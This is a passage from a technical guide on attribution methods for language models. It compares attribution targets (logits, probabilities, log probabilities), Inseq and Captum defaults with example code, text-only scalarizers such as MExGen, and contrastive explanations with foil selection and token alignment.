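One way to reduce the computation is to explain only the final answer and treat the reasoning as part of the input. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* uses integrated gradients this way to find which parts of the reasoning influenced the answer, so that developers can train models on them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) calls the task thought attribution and distinguishes it from attribution to user-supplied context.

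This is less helpful to someone who wants to know which parts of the prompt mattered. Pan and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an open model, on a task of finding several facts scattered through a long text. They attributed its correct answers with AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. As the reasoning grew longer, the reasoning tokens' share of the total attribution score rose from about 80% to over 90%. When the model answered directly, the highest-scoring tenth of the prompt contained 26% of the tokens it needed, but with long reasoning this fell below 10%.

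*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* tries to recover the missing influence from the attribution matrix. Its method, CAGE, sets negative scores to zero, makes the scores at each step sum to 1, and multiplies them along every path from the prompt to the output. In the "think outside the box" illustration, "should" has a direct score of 0.02 for "box", and the path through "think" adds about 0.04. Including every path brings the share for "should" to about 0.15.

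CAGE improved the faithfulness of existing methods by up to 40% on average in its developers' tests. They present it as a simplified account of how influence spreads, since a model's calculations don't follow such simple multiplication. Inseq's default scores are already positive and sum to 1 at each step, so a user could apply the same arithmetic to a saved matrix. But the matrix must cover all the reasoning, so the user still has to run the full loop.

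Pan and colleagues avoid most of that computation with a method called FlashTrace. It treats a whole passage of output as one target and adds up the attention that the passage gives to each earlier token before doing the more computationally intensive calculations. It then uses the scores on the reasoning as weights for another round, which traces the important reasoning back to the prompt. They report that FlashTrace is more than 130 times faster than existing methods and that a single extra round was enough to improve faithfulness. FlashTrace's scores can't be negative, so it can't identify a passage that made the answer less likely.

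In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a method that keeps the signs. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with the tokens of interest masked, holding the response fixed. One backward sweep divides the change in the response's total log probability among those tokens, so their scores add up to that change. The sweep replaces the usual derivatives with slopes between the two runs. For example, if part of a network squares its input, a move from 1 to 3 raises the output by 8. The derivative at 3 is 6, which would predict a rise of 12. The slope between the two points is 4, which over a distance of 2 gives exactly 8.

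On 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and FlashTrace took 12.2 with one round of tracing. DeltaTrace also used less memory, 18.8 gigabytes against 21.5. Liang and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens first and measured how quickly the response became less likely. With Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did best on 10 of 13 tasks, and FlashTrace did best on the other three, which require the model to look up several items at once. The test is somewhat biased toward DeltaTrace because it masks tokens with the same end-of-text marker that DeltaTrace uses to calculate its scores. DeltaTrace gives one score per prompt token for the selected output, so getting the full matrix would require running it for each output token.

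Multi-turn agent conversations have a similar problem, since the source of an answer may lie several turns back. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces each of the assistant's intermediate turns back through its own context. On TauBench, a set of agent conversations, this raised the average share of correct source turns found from 18% to 87% for two attention-based methods. But it also raised the share from 39.8% to 76.5% for a search method that compares the meaning of the turns without using the model's internals. Much of the improvement may therefore come from following the structure of the conversation, so finding the right source turn is weak evidence that the scores reflect what the model used.

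## Choosing which output quantity to explain

The attribution target for an output token is usually the token's logit, its probability or the logarithm of its probability. The same word in a prompt can have the highest score with one of these targets and a score of zero with another.

### Logits, probabilities and log probabilities

Softmax connects the three quantities. Let $w$ be the output token to explain. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula and differentiating it gives the first line below, and the chain rule gives the second:

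$$\nabla \log P(w) = \nabla \ell_w - \sum_{v \in V} P(v)\,\nabla \ell_v$$

$$\nabla P(w) = P(w)\,\nabla \log P(w)$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to the numbers in the input embeddings. In the first line, an input's effect on the log probability is its effect on the token's own logit minus its average effect on the logits of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. The second line multiplies this difference by the token's current probability.

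Suppose there are three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the method explains the first. Increasing input feature $i$ by one unit raises all three logits by 2. Increasing feature $j$ by one unit raises only the first logit, by 1. Their gradient scores are:

| Target | Feature $i$ | Feature $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 |
| Log probability | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 − 0.90 = 0.1 |
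| Probability | 0.90 × 0 = 0 | 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

Suppose input token $i$ raises the logit of every possible output token by 2, while $j$ raises only the target token's logit by 1. If we explain the target's logit, $i$ looks twice as important as $j$, although $i$ has no effect on what the model writes. Contrastive attribution instead explains the difference between two tokens' logits, which cancels any change they share.

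Log probability and probability disagree less. Within one generation step, the second identity multiplies every gradient by the same number, so the inputs keep their order and relative sizes. Across steps, however, the two targets give different weights to the same effect. The scores for $j$ depend as follows on the probability of the token it favours:

| Probability of the token | Logit | Log probability | Probability |
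|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Lowering a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.10 makes its log-probability score nine times as large but leaves its probability score unchanged. One unlikely token can therefore dominate a text's total log-probability score, whereas a total of probability scores gives the most weight to tokens with a probability near one half.

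Both targets produce very small gradients for a token the model was almost certain to write. These gradients come from subtracting two nearly equal quantities, so rounding errors can be a noticeable part of them, especially at low numerical precision. Rescaling the scores at each step to sum to 1, as Inseq does by default, then brings them up to ordinary size, errors included. A logit target doesn't have this weakness, which is one reason to use it despite the problem with feature $i$.

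Feature ablation also ranks features in the same order whether the target is probability or log probability, but the gaps between their scores change. Suppose that removing one word lowers a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.45, and removing another lowers it from 0.90 to 0.009. The second word looks about twice as important as the first if the target is probability (0.89 against 0.45), and more than six times as important if it is log probability (4.6 against 0.69).

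With integrated gradients, even the ranking of input words can change depending on whether the target is probability or log probability. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 at the baseline to 0.90 at the actual input, the rise from 0.001 to 0.10 accounts for about two thirds of the total increase in log probability but only 11% of the increase in probability. Words that have most of their effect early on the path therefore rank higher when the target is log probability.

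### What the libraries explain by default

Captum's classes for language models use log probability by default. The attr_target setting can switch the perturbation-based class, LLMAttribution, to plain probability, but the gradient-based class has no such setting.

Plain probability is a poor target for a long answer because Captum multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. An answer of 25 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a joint probability of about 0.004. With feature ablation, no part of the prompt can score above that, even if the answer would be impossible without it. With 500 such tokens, the product is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number and becomes zero.

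Inseq uses plain probability by default, both for every model and in its attribute-context command. Passing logprob=True with the probability target switches the output to log probability.

The Inseq tutorial *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* defends the default by noting that most studies explain logits and claiming that softmax doesn't affect the scores. The claim about softmax is wrong. In the example above, softmax changed the scores of $i$ and $j$ from 2 and 1 to 0 and 0.09. Softmax preserves the order of the candidate tokens but can change how much each input affects them. Scores from Inseq's default setting are therefore not directly comparable with published scores for logits, even for the same model and method.

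Ecco also builds on Captum's attribution methods, according to Miglani and colleagues, but its target can't be inferred from this because Captum and Inseq share methods and still have different targets. To identify the target in an installed version of Ecco or LIT, a user can pick one output token, compute the gradients of its logit, log probability and probability directly in PyTorch, and compare them with the library's gradient scores. Both calculations have to combine each embedding's values in the same way. If the library displays only rescaled scores, the test can still distinguish a logit from the other two quantities, but not log probability from probability.

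The target also determines how to read a score. Miglani and colleagues describe their scores for Dave's interests as effects on the model's probability, but "Palm Coast" scores 1.08 for golfing, and a probability can't change by more than 1. On a natural-log scale, 1.08 means that including the city made golfing about 2.9 times as likely, averaged over the combinations of other features that the Shapley method tried.

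In another test, Miglani and colleagues asked a model whether a favourable film review was positive or negative, and included four example reviews with answers in the prompt. Measured against a prompt with no examples, the Shapley values of the examples for the answer "Positive" were −0.04, −0.28, −0.21 and −0.04. The only example whose answer was "Positive" had the lowest value, −0.28. Shapley values add up to the total change, so if these are log probabilities, the four examples together cut the probability of "Positive" to about 57% of what it was without them.

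This looks like evidence that the examples misled the model, but the target covers only one way of writing the answer. Some of the lost probability may have gone to "Negative" and some to lowercase "positive". Telling these apart requires a different target.

### Inseq's other built-in targets

In Inseq, the step_scores setting records a step function's value at each generation step, while the attributed_fn setting makes the function the attribution target. Changing the target affects only methods that depend on the model's output, so it has no effect on attention weights or value zeroing.

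| Step function | What it computes | What it can help to explain as a target |
|---|---|---|
| entropy | How widely the model spreads probability over the vocabulary | Why the model was uncertain at this point |
| kl_divergence | How far the whole prediction differs between two contexts | Why a change of context altered the prediction |
| pcxmi | The logarithm of the ratio of one token's probabilities in two contexts | Why a change of context made this token more or less likely |
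| mc_dropout_prob_avg | The token's probability relative to predictions made with random noise | Why the token's probability stood out from the noisy ones |

Entropy doesn't depend on which token the model chose. In the three-token example it is 0.36, against a maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely tokens. With entropy as the target, feature $j$ scores −0.23 because it strengthens the token that is already the most likely, which reduces the model's uncertainty. Feature $i$ scores zero again. Inseq's default way of combining scores discards the minus sign, so a user who wants to know whether a word raised or lowered the model's uncertainty has to keep the signed scores.

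The Kullback-Leibler divergence (kl_divergence) compares two complete predictions. Suppose that removing a sentence from the prompt changes the three probabilities from 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. A target based only on the first token shows no change, but the divergence is 0.18 because the probabilities of the other two tokens have swapped. Inseq does not allow this function as a target unless the user also sets contrast_force_inputs, which makes it score the alternative input, and warns that the results may otherwise be unexpected.

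Pointwise contextual cross-mutual information (pcxmi) measures how much a change of context affects one token. If the token has a probability of 0.2 in the original context and 0.8 in the alternative one, the function returns $\log_2(0.8/0.2) = 2$. The sign depends on which context the user supplies as the original. If the original is the fuller context, and removing a helpful sentence lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the function returns −2. in_context_pvi computes the same quantity with natural logarithms, so the two targets differ only by a constant factor.

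The fourth function in the table uses dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Inseq's *Step Functions* describes its result as an average of noisy probabilities and recommends it for more robust scores. The published code instead subtracts the average of five noisy predictions from the normal one and divides the difference by their standard deviation. If the normal probability is 0.60 and the noisy ones average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05, it returns 1, not 0.55. A model without dropout or other randomness produces five identical predictions, so the function divides by zero. The function also leaves the model in training mode, so it is best to compute other scores in a separate run.

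Two other Inseq functions, perplexity and top_p_size, need care. The code calculates perplexity as 2 to the power of the cross-entropy, but PyTorch computes cross-entropy in natural logarithms, so the base should be $e$. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the function returns 24 instead of 100. The top_p_size function counts how many of the most likely tokens it takes to reach a given total probability. This count changes in jumps and has no useful derivative, so gradient-based methods can't explain it. The code also adds up the counts for all texts in a batch, so the function needs a batch size of one.

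It often makes sense to use one function to find the interesting tokens and another to explain them, as the attribute-context command does. In an example on Ecosyste.ms, GPT-2 is given "George was sick yesterday. His colleagues asked him to come" and continues with "to the hospital. He said he was fine". The command first computes the divergence between the predictions with and without the opening sentence. Only "hospital" exceeds the threshold of 0.43, with a divergence of 0.55. The command then explains the change in the probability of "hospital" and shows that the word depends on "sick". This second step takes more computation, but it covers only one token instead of the whole continuation.

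### Writing a custom target

An Inseq step function receives the model, its output and the current input, and returns one number for each text in the batch. The following example deals with the capital-letter problem by adding up the probabilities of several spellings of an answer. It uses the question about 3 + 3 again:

```python
import inseq

def log_prob_any(args, token_ids):
    logits = args.attribution_model.output2logits(args.forward_output)
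    log_probs = logits.log_softmax(dim=-1)
    return log_probs[:, token_ids].logsumexp(dim=-1)

inseq.register_step_function(fn=log_prob_any, identifier="log_prob_any")

model = inseq.load_model("gpt2", "saliency")
yes_ids = model.convert_tokens_to_ids(["Ġyes", "ĠYes"])

out = model.attribute(
    "Question: Does 3 + 3 equal 6? Answer:",
    attributed_fn="log_prob_any",
    token_ids=yes_ids,
    generation_args={"max_new_tokens": 1},
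)
```

The function's first line gets the logits, and the second converts them to log probabilities. The third selects the listed tokens and returns the logarithm of their combined probability. GPT-2's vocabulary uses the character "Ġ" for a space before a word. The last setting limits the output to one token because the target makes sense only where the model gives its answer. The function doesn't use the token the model generated, so it can explain the support for "yes" even when the model outputs "no".

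Suppose that "yes" and "Yes" each have a probability of 0.45, and that a word in the prompt raises the logit of "yes" by 1 and lowers the logit of "Yes" by 1. The word scores 1 when the target is the log probability of "yes". It scores zero with the combined target, which better describes a word that affects only capitalization.

Registering the function gives it a name that users can pass to attributed_fn or step_scores. For a one-off attribution, they can pass the function itself as attributed_fn without registering it. Extra parameters, such as token_ids here, go directly into the attribute call. If a step score parameter has the same name as one of Inseq's own, the user can put it in the step_scores_args dictionary. An optional aggregate_map sets how Inseq combines the recorded values when it merges several tokens into one, for example by adding log probabilities. The map doesn't affect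 the attribution scores.

Some step functions are informative to record but can't serve as targets. For example, Inseq's *Estimating Prediction Confidence with Tuned Lens* registers one that gives a token a higher score if it becomes the top prediction at an earlier layer. This score depends on a layer number, so it has the same problem with gradients as top_p_size.

Miglani and colleagues describe Captum as supporting custom functions of the logits, such as entropy, but the code for its LLMAttribution class accepts only "log_prob" and "prob". A comment in the code lists support for custom functions as work still to do. Users cannot get around this limit by wrapping the model in a function, because the class needs an actual model that can generate text.

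Captum's general methods still allow custom targets, because they accept "any modification" of the model's forward function, according to Captum's *Layer Attribution*. This one returns entropy:

```python
from captum.attr import FeatureAblation

def next_token_entropy(input_ids):
    log_probs = model(input_ids).logits[:, -1].log_softmax(dim=-1)
    return -(log_probs.exp() * log_probs).sum(dim=-1)

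scores = FeatureAblation(next_token_entropy).attribute(
    input_ids, baselines=replacement_id
)
```

Here `model` is a Hugging Face model, `input_ids` holds the tokenized prompt, and `replacement_id` is the token that Captum substitutes for each prompt token in turn. A positive score means the token made the model's prediction less certain. The scores explain only the next token, so the user has to write a loop to explain a longer output.

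### Targets for models that return only text

For services that return no probabilities, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, turn a change of text into a number. Their method, MExGen, removes part of the context, lets the model write a new output and measures how similar it is to the original one. They call the function that produces this number a scalarizer, and they test five that need only text:

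- Sim compares vectors that represent the two texts as a whole.
- BERT uses BERTScore, which compares vectors for the individual tokens of the two texts.
- BART measures how likely a second language model would be to write the original output after reading the new one.
- SUMM does the same with a model trained to write summaries.
- Log NLI estimates whether the new text follows logically from the original.

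A sixth, Log Prob, is the average log probability of the original output's tokens, for use when the model's logits are available. Captum sums the log probabilities instead, which only multiplies all the scores for a given output by the same number.

The simplest version of MExGen removes one unit of text at a time and records how far the similarity falls. Two other versions, C-LIME and L-SHAP, adapt LIME and Shapley values so that the number of calls grows only linearly with the number of units. To limit the number of calls on long documents, MExGen first scores large units such as sentences, then divides only the most important ones into phrases or words. The code is part of ICX360.

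An example in the paper shows how the choice of scalarizer can affect the result. A model is given a short biography of Beyoncé and asked where she was born. It answers that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the passage about Houston, the model replies that the answer is not in the context, and the similarity is 0.01. When the biography says only that she was born in Houston, the model writes "She was born in Houston", and the similarity is 0.4, although this answer is just as correct. A user who cares only about the facts could write a scalarizer that checks whether the answer names the same city.

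Text-only scalarizers also miss changes that don't affect the wording. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of a token from 0.90 to 0.60, a model that always picks the most probable token will still write the same word, and the sentence scores zero. With log probability as the target, it would score 0.41. Conversely, when two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a small change in their probabilities can produce a completely different text. However, a text-only scalarizer measures what the model would write instead, which a target based on the fixed original output can't do.

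Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that rankings from the text-only scalarizers correlated much more strongly with each other than with those from Log Prob. When the scalarizers ranked parts of news articles summarised by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, the correlation between Log Prob and the other five was between 0.43 and 0.58, whereas the correlation between BERT and Sim was 0.91. For Flan-T5-Large answering questions, Log Prob's correlations with the others were between 0.44 and 0.47, while the others' correlations with each other were at least 0.77. The paper's introduction describes some text-only scalarizers' scores as close to those based on log probabilities, which seems generous for correlations of this size.

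One study measured faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring parts of the input first and recording how quickly the output changed. It measured that change with several scalarizers, and scores generally did better when measured with the same scalarizer that had produced them. Scores produced with Log Prob did well under every scalarizer, so the study recommends Log Prob when log probabilities are available. BERT seems to be the best substitute when they are not.

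All three versions of MExGen outperformed PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's method for long texts, on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Scores are the average change in the output as up to a fifth of the tokens are removed. The largest advantage was for Llama-3-8B on question answering, where MExGen scored 57.0 and PartitionSHAP 38.5. The exception was Flan-UL2 on one set of news summaries, where PartitionSHAP led by 33.2 to 32.1. The change was measured on PartitionSHAP's own target, which should not have disadvantaged it. MExGen could be compared with Captum's version of LIME in only one setting, partly because Captum needs access to the logits. In that setting, MExGen's C-LIME did better than Captum's LIME with the same units and the same number of calls.

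They also asked two models to rank the parts of an article by importance to the summary each had just written. With Log Prob, MExGen's scores for Granite-3.3-8B were at least twice as good as the model's own ranking on this measure. With BART, the only kind of target they could use for the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the gap was smaller. On one dataset, removing one unit at a time only matched DeepSeek-V3's own ranking, with both scoring 13.5. These comparisons favour MExGen because the same scalarizer was used to compute its scores and evaluate the results.

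In a user study, 88 machine learning practitioners compared highlighted articles, and 57% thought BERT explained the summary more faithfully, against 35% for Log Prob. Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that explanations may sometimes be no worse with text-only access. But they acknowledge that the study measured perceived faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausibility. The removal tests are better evidence about what the model used, and they favour log probabilities.

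## Asking why the model wrote one continuation rather than another

Explaining why a model preferred its output to a particular alternative requires attributing a difference between the two outputs. The user picks the alternative, which is called a foil. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) develops such explanations for text classifiers, and *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) extends the idea to language models.

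In the paper's opening example, GPT-2 is given "Can you stop the dog from" and continues with "barking". Ordinary scores are usually highest for the word just before the prediction, here "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" also end in "-ing". Contrastive scores highlight "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking".

### The formulas

Let $a$ be the token the model wrote, $b$ the foil, $x$ the input and $x_i$ the embedding of input token $i$. Yin and Neubig write $q$ for the model's output score for a token. The contrastive gradient is

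$$g^*_i = \nabla_{x_i}\big[q(a \mid x) - q(b \mid x)\big]$$

They turn it into one score per token in two ways. The contrastive gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the numbers in $g^*_i$, so it has no sign. Contrastive gradient × input multiplies each number by the matching number in the embedding and adds the products, which keeps the sign. A third version, contrastive erasure, sets the token's embedding to zero and runs the model again:

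$$S^*_i = \big[q(a \mid x) - q(a \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(b \mid x) - q(b \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

Here $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without token $i$. Suppose that erasing "from" lowers the logits of "barking" and "crying" by 5 each, and that erasing "dog" lowers them by 3 and 0.5. Ordinary erasure for "barking" ranks "from" first, with a score of 5 compared with 3 for "dog". Contrastive erasure gives "from" a score of 0 and "dog" a score of 2.5, so "dog" multiplies the ratio of the probability of "barking" to that of "crying" by about 12.

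It makes no difference whether $q$ is a logit or a log probability. Softmax subtracts the same quantity from every logit to get the log probabilities, so that quantity cancels:

$$\log P(a) - \log P(b) = \ell_a - \ell_b$$

This holds for any input, so it covers erasure and integrated gradients as well as plain gradients. A difference between plain probabilities doesn't simplify in this way. Suppose that the target, the foil and a third token have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The softmax gradients from the previous section then give these scores:

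| Logit that the feature raises by 1 | Score for the logit difference | Score for the probability difference |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 1 | 0.42 |
| Foil only | −1 | −0.39 |
| Target and foil | 0 | 0.03 |
| Third token only | 0 | −0.03 |

A feature that helps the target and the foil equally still scores 0.03 on the probability difference. Both tokens gain probability from the third token, and the target gains twice as much because it started twice as likely. The probability difference therefore reflects both the choice between $a$ and $b$ and the choice between those two and everything else.

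Yin and Neubig don't firmly commit to either logits or probabilities. They define $q$ as the model's output, "such as the output logit", but their discussion of limitations mentions a difference between probabilities. A comment in Inseq's source code identifies the logit difference, `contrast_logits_diff`, as their original target. The function that Inseq's guides recommend, `contrast_prob_diff`, subtracts plain probabilities unless the user sets `logprob=True`. That setting is better for most contrastive questions, because a word that raises both candidates' probabilities by the same factor then scores zero.

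### The evidence for contrastive scores

Yin and Neubig first tested whether contrastive scores find the words that should determine which form is grammatical. They used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one respect, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". They chose 12 of its 67 sets, each containing 1,000 pairs, to cover five grammatical phenomena. For each set, they wrote a rule to identify the deciding word, which is "teenagers" in this example. They then checked how highly each method ranked that word.

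The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the deciding word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second:

| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The contrastive version did modestly better in all six comparisons. Random scores reached 0.58 for GPT-2 and 0.59 for GPT-Neo, since "Many teenagers were helping" has only a few words to choose from. On another measure, the total score given to the deciding words, contrastive gradient × input did worse than the ordinary version for GPT-2 (0.15 against 0.25).

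Contrastive scores usually helped more when the deciding word was further from the prediction. Across the 12 sets, the correlation between this distance and the improvement in rank ranged from 0.62 to 0.84 for the three methods on GPT-2. On GPT-Neo, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.41 for the two gradient-based methods, but −0.51 for erasure.

The test assumes that the model uses the word a grammarian would use, so it measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness. This matters most when the model prefers the ungrammatical sentence. Contrastive scores did better in all nine combinations of method and measure when GPT-2 chose correctly, but when it chose incorrectly they did better in four, worse in four and equally well in one. The mixed results don't show that the method failed, because a model that got the grammar wrong may not have used the deciding word at all.

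One of the 12 rules is also doubtful. It treats "Even" as the deciding word in "Even these trucks have often slowed", whose ungrammatical partner has "ever" in place of "often". But both sentences begin with "Even". "Ever" is ungrammatical here because the sentence lacks a word such as "not", and an attribution method can't score missing words.

In Yin and Neubig's second experiment, ten graduate students in machine learning tried to predict which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. Half of the 20 word pairs came from BLiMP, and the other half were pairs that GPT-2 often confused in Wikipedia text. Each student worked on ten pairs and saw 40 sentences per pair, all with the same randomly chosen type of explanation. Yin and Neubig arranged the examples so that the model was right half the time.

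| Explanation shown | Correct predictions | Correct when the model was wrong | Students found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The percentages imply 800 answers for each type of explanation, so the contrastive versions produced 13 more correct answers with gradient × input and 12 more with erasure. Yin and Neubig report that both gains are statistically significant, using a statistical model that adjusts for differences between students and word pairs. Without that adjustment, gains of this size could easily be due to chance. When GPT-2 was wrong, no explanation raised accuracy much above the 50% expected from guessing. The clearest result is that students found contrastive erasure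 useful far more often than ordinary erasure, though that doesn't measure faithfulness.

The students also saw each explanation while making their prediction. Earlier researchers had warned that this can give away the answer, though Yin and Neubig considered the risk small for highlighted words.

### Choosing a foil

How informative a contrastive score is depends on the foil. If the model wrote "he", using "she" as the foil gives scores that concern gender, while using "the" mixes gender with the choice between a pronoun and an article. The best foil usually differs from the actual output in one relevant respect. For example, Sarti and colleagues used "Rome" as the foil for "Paris" in their study of factual recall in GPT-2.

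Yin and Neubig's third experiment suggests that foils of the same kind often give similar scores. For each of 80 common words, they used two methods to compute scores against 10,000 foils in 500 sentences. The resulting 800 million explanations took about 48 hours to compute on eight graphics processors. They then grouped foils with similar scores. For the target "he", one group contained only feminine pronouns. For "man", one group contained mostly inanimate nouns, such as "ship", "glass" and "honey", but also "mouse" and "fish".

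The target "black" had two groups of foils, one of colours such as "white" and "green" and one of words such as "Asian", "Italian" and "American". A user who asks why the model wrote "black" could therefore get different answers depending on whether the foil is a colour or a nationality. It makes sense to try two or three foils of the same kind. If the scores change substantially, the explanation applies only to that particular foil, not to all words of its kind.

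Another option is to combine several foils. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* suggests this as future work for classifiers. For a language model, the target can be the log probability of the actual token minus the logarithm of the foils' combined probability. This would let a user compare "he" with "she", "She" and "her" at once. If the foils include every other token in the vocabulary, the target becomes

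$$\log P(a) - \log\big(1 - P(a)\big)$$

The gradient of the log odds of $a$, $\log \frac{P(a)}{1 - P(a)}$, is the gradient of $\log P(a)$ divided by $1 - P(a)$. This divisor is the same for every input, so the inputs keep the same relative scores. Ordinary attribution of a log probability is therefore contrastive attribution with "any other token" as the foil, up to a constant factor. This explains why ordinary attribution often highlights words like "from", after which most other tokens would be ungrammatical.

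A foil that the model would hardly ever produce causes different problems for the logit difference and the probability difference. Suppose the actual token has a probability of 0.6 and the foil 0.001. A feature that raises only the foil's logit by 1 scores −1 on the logit difference, but only about −0.0016 on the probability difference. With contrast_prob_diff at its default setting, the scores are then almost the same as for the actual token alone. The logit difference does describe the contrast, but with a token that the model was never close to producing. Inseq's contrast_prob function can record the foil's probability, so users can easily check it first.

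A foil that begins with the same token as the model's output needs more care. Suppose someone asks why GPT2-XL wrote 1564 and not 1563. If the tokenizer splits both numbers after "15", the contrast at the first token is zero for every input. The useful comparison is between "64" and "63", with "15" already in the prefix. Inseq's introductory guide gives a harder case: "helpless" might become "_hel" and "pless", while "helpful" becomes "_hel", "pf" and "ul". The guide calls contrastive attribution in such cases an open research question.

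Users can compare whole words or answers without matching their tokens by supplying each text through forced decoding, scoring the prompt against the text's total log probability, and subtracting one set of signed scores from the other. For "helpless" and "helpful", the shared first token cancels, leaving "pless" compared with "pf" and "ul" together. Captum's LLMAttribution attributes the log probability of a whole answer to the prompt, so the difference between two feature ablation runs with different answers gives contrastive erasure scores. This method doesn't show which part of a long foil caused the difference, and an unusual foil can distort the comparison, as unusual text can whenever decoding is forced.

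### Comparing outputs in Inseq

Inseq takes the foil through the contrast_targets setting. The following code adapts an example from its guide, in which an English-to-Italian model has to choose between the masculine "il" and the feminine "la" for "the manager":

```python
import inseq

model = inseq.load_model("Helsinki-NLP/opus-mt-en-it", "input_x_gradient")

out = model.attribute(
    "I said hi to the manager",
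    "Ho salutato il manager",
    attributed_fn="contrast_prob_diff",
    contrast_targets="Ho salutato la manager",
    logprob=True,
    step_scores=["contrast_prob_diff"],
)

signed_scores = out[0].source_attributions.sum(dim=-1)
```

The last line adds up the numbers for each source token and keeps the sign, which Inseq's standard display discards. A positive score in the column for "il" means that the source token pushed the model towards "il" rather than "la", at least according to gradient × input.

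This weakens the conclusion in Inseq's own tutorial. The tutorial describes "il" as 70% more likely than "la", says that the word "manager" had the most influence, and calls the result a textbook example of gender bias. If the 70% is a difference in probability, as the function's definition suggests, "il" was at least 5.7 times as likely, which is good evidence that the model favored the masculine. But the tutorial displays unsigned scores, which don't show whether "manager" made "il" more or less likely.

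With a decoder-only model, the user passes the prompt followed by the answer as one text, and the prompt followed by the foil as another. In an example on Ecosyste.ms, the prompt contains a description of two ways to travel to work and a question about which is faster. The example compares the prompt followed by "1" with the prompt followed by "2". The method suits this question because it has only two sensible answers, each a single digit.

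According to Inseq, the contrast_sources setting applies to encoder-decoder models and can measure how the probability of the same output token changes when the source text changes. For the Dutch mistranslation of "The teacher loses her job", a user could supply "The teacher loses his job" as the contrasting source and see how much more likely "zijn" (his) becomes.

This comparison is more useful as a recorded score than as an attribution target. The probability of "zijn" after the alternative sentence doesn't change when a word in the original sentence changes, so subtracting it from the target should leave the original words' scores unchanged unless the user turns on contrast_force_inputs.

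### Matching the tokens of the two texts

Inseq compares the two outputs token by token, so their tokens must be paired. Version 0.4.0 required a one-to-one match. Since version 0.5.0, the texts can have different lengths, and according to Ecosyste.ms, Inseq aligns them from the right by default. If one text has an extra sentence at the beginning, the shared endings still match.

It works badly when the extra word comes in the middle. If the foil is "Ho salutato la nuova manager" (the new manager, feminine), and each word is one token, the two alignments are:

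| Original token | Matched from the right | Intended match |
|---|---|---|
| Ho | salutato | Ho |
| salutato | la | salutato |
| il | nuova | la |
| manager | manager | manager |

The column for "il" now shows why the model wrote "il" rather than "nuova", though a user would probably read it as a comparison with "la". The contrast_targets_alignments setting fixes this with a list of paired positions, here (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4). The positions refer to tokens, so a real list has to match how the tokenizer splits the words. Inseq's reference page describes the default as a one-to-one match of all available tokens and doesn't mention the right-hand side, which is another reason to set the alignment explicitly when the lengths differ.

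Setting the alignment to "auto" makes Inseq match tokens by meaning, using the multilingual text encoder LaBSE. Ecosyste.ms recommends this setting for tasks such as translation, where both texts express the same content. Automatic alignment is less suitable for two answers that disagree, since key words in one may have no counterpart in the other.

The recorded contrast_prob_diff values are a simple way to check the alignment. Before the two texts diverge, each step compares a token with itself after the same prefix, so the difference should be zero. In the faulty alignment above, the first step compares "Ho" with "salutato", so the difference will almost certainly be large. Inseq's display also shows the token pairs that differ, such as "il → nuova". Both checks test whether Inseq made the comparison the user intended, not whether that comparison is sensible.

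The first token at which the texts differ is also the easiest to interpret. After that token, the two texts have different prefixes, and Inseq's documentation is inconsistent about which prefix is used to score the foil. According to the reference page, the foil's score is computed assuming the same context, but the simplified code in the tutorial gives each foil token its own prefix. If the prefixes differ, the difference in logits no longer equals the difference in log probabilities. Log probabilities are then the safer choice, because logits have no common scale across contexts.

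Sarti and colleagues' Dutch example shows how later columns can mix two effects. They compared "leraar … zijn" with "leerkracht … haar", which changes both the noun and the pronoun. The noun's share of the score for the pronoun rose from 0.13 to 0.31. This rise may come from using a gender-neutral noun or from scoring a different pronoun, and the comparison can't separate the two.

### Turkish pronouns and occupations

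Sarti and colleagues also used Inseq to study gender bias in a Turkish-to-English translation model. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it". The researchers put 49 occupations into the sentence "O bir …" ("He or she is a …"). The model translated the pronoun as "she" for only five of them and never used a gender-neutral form.

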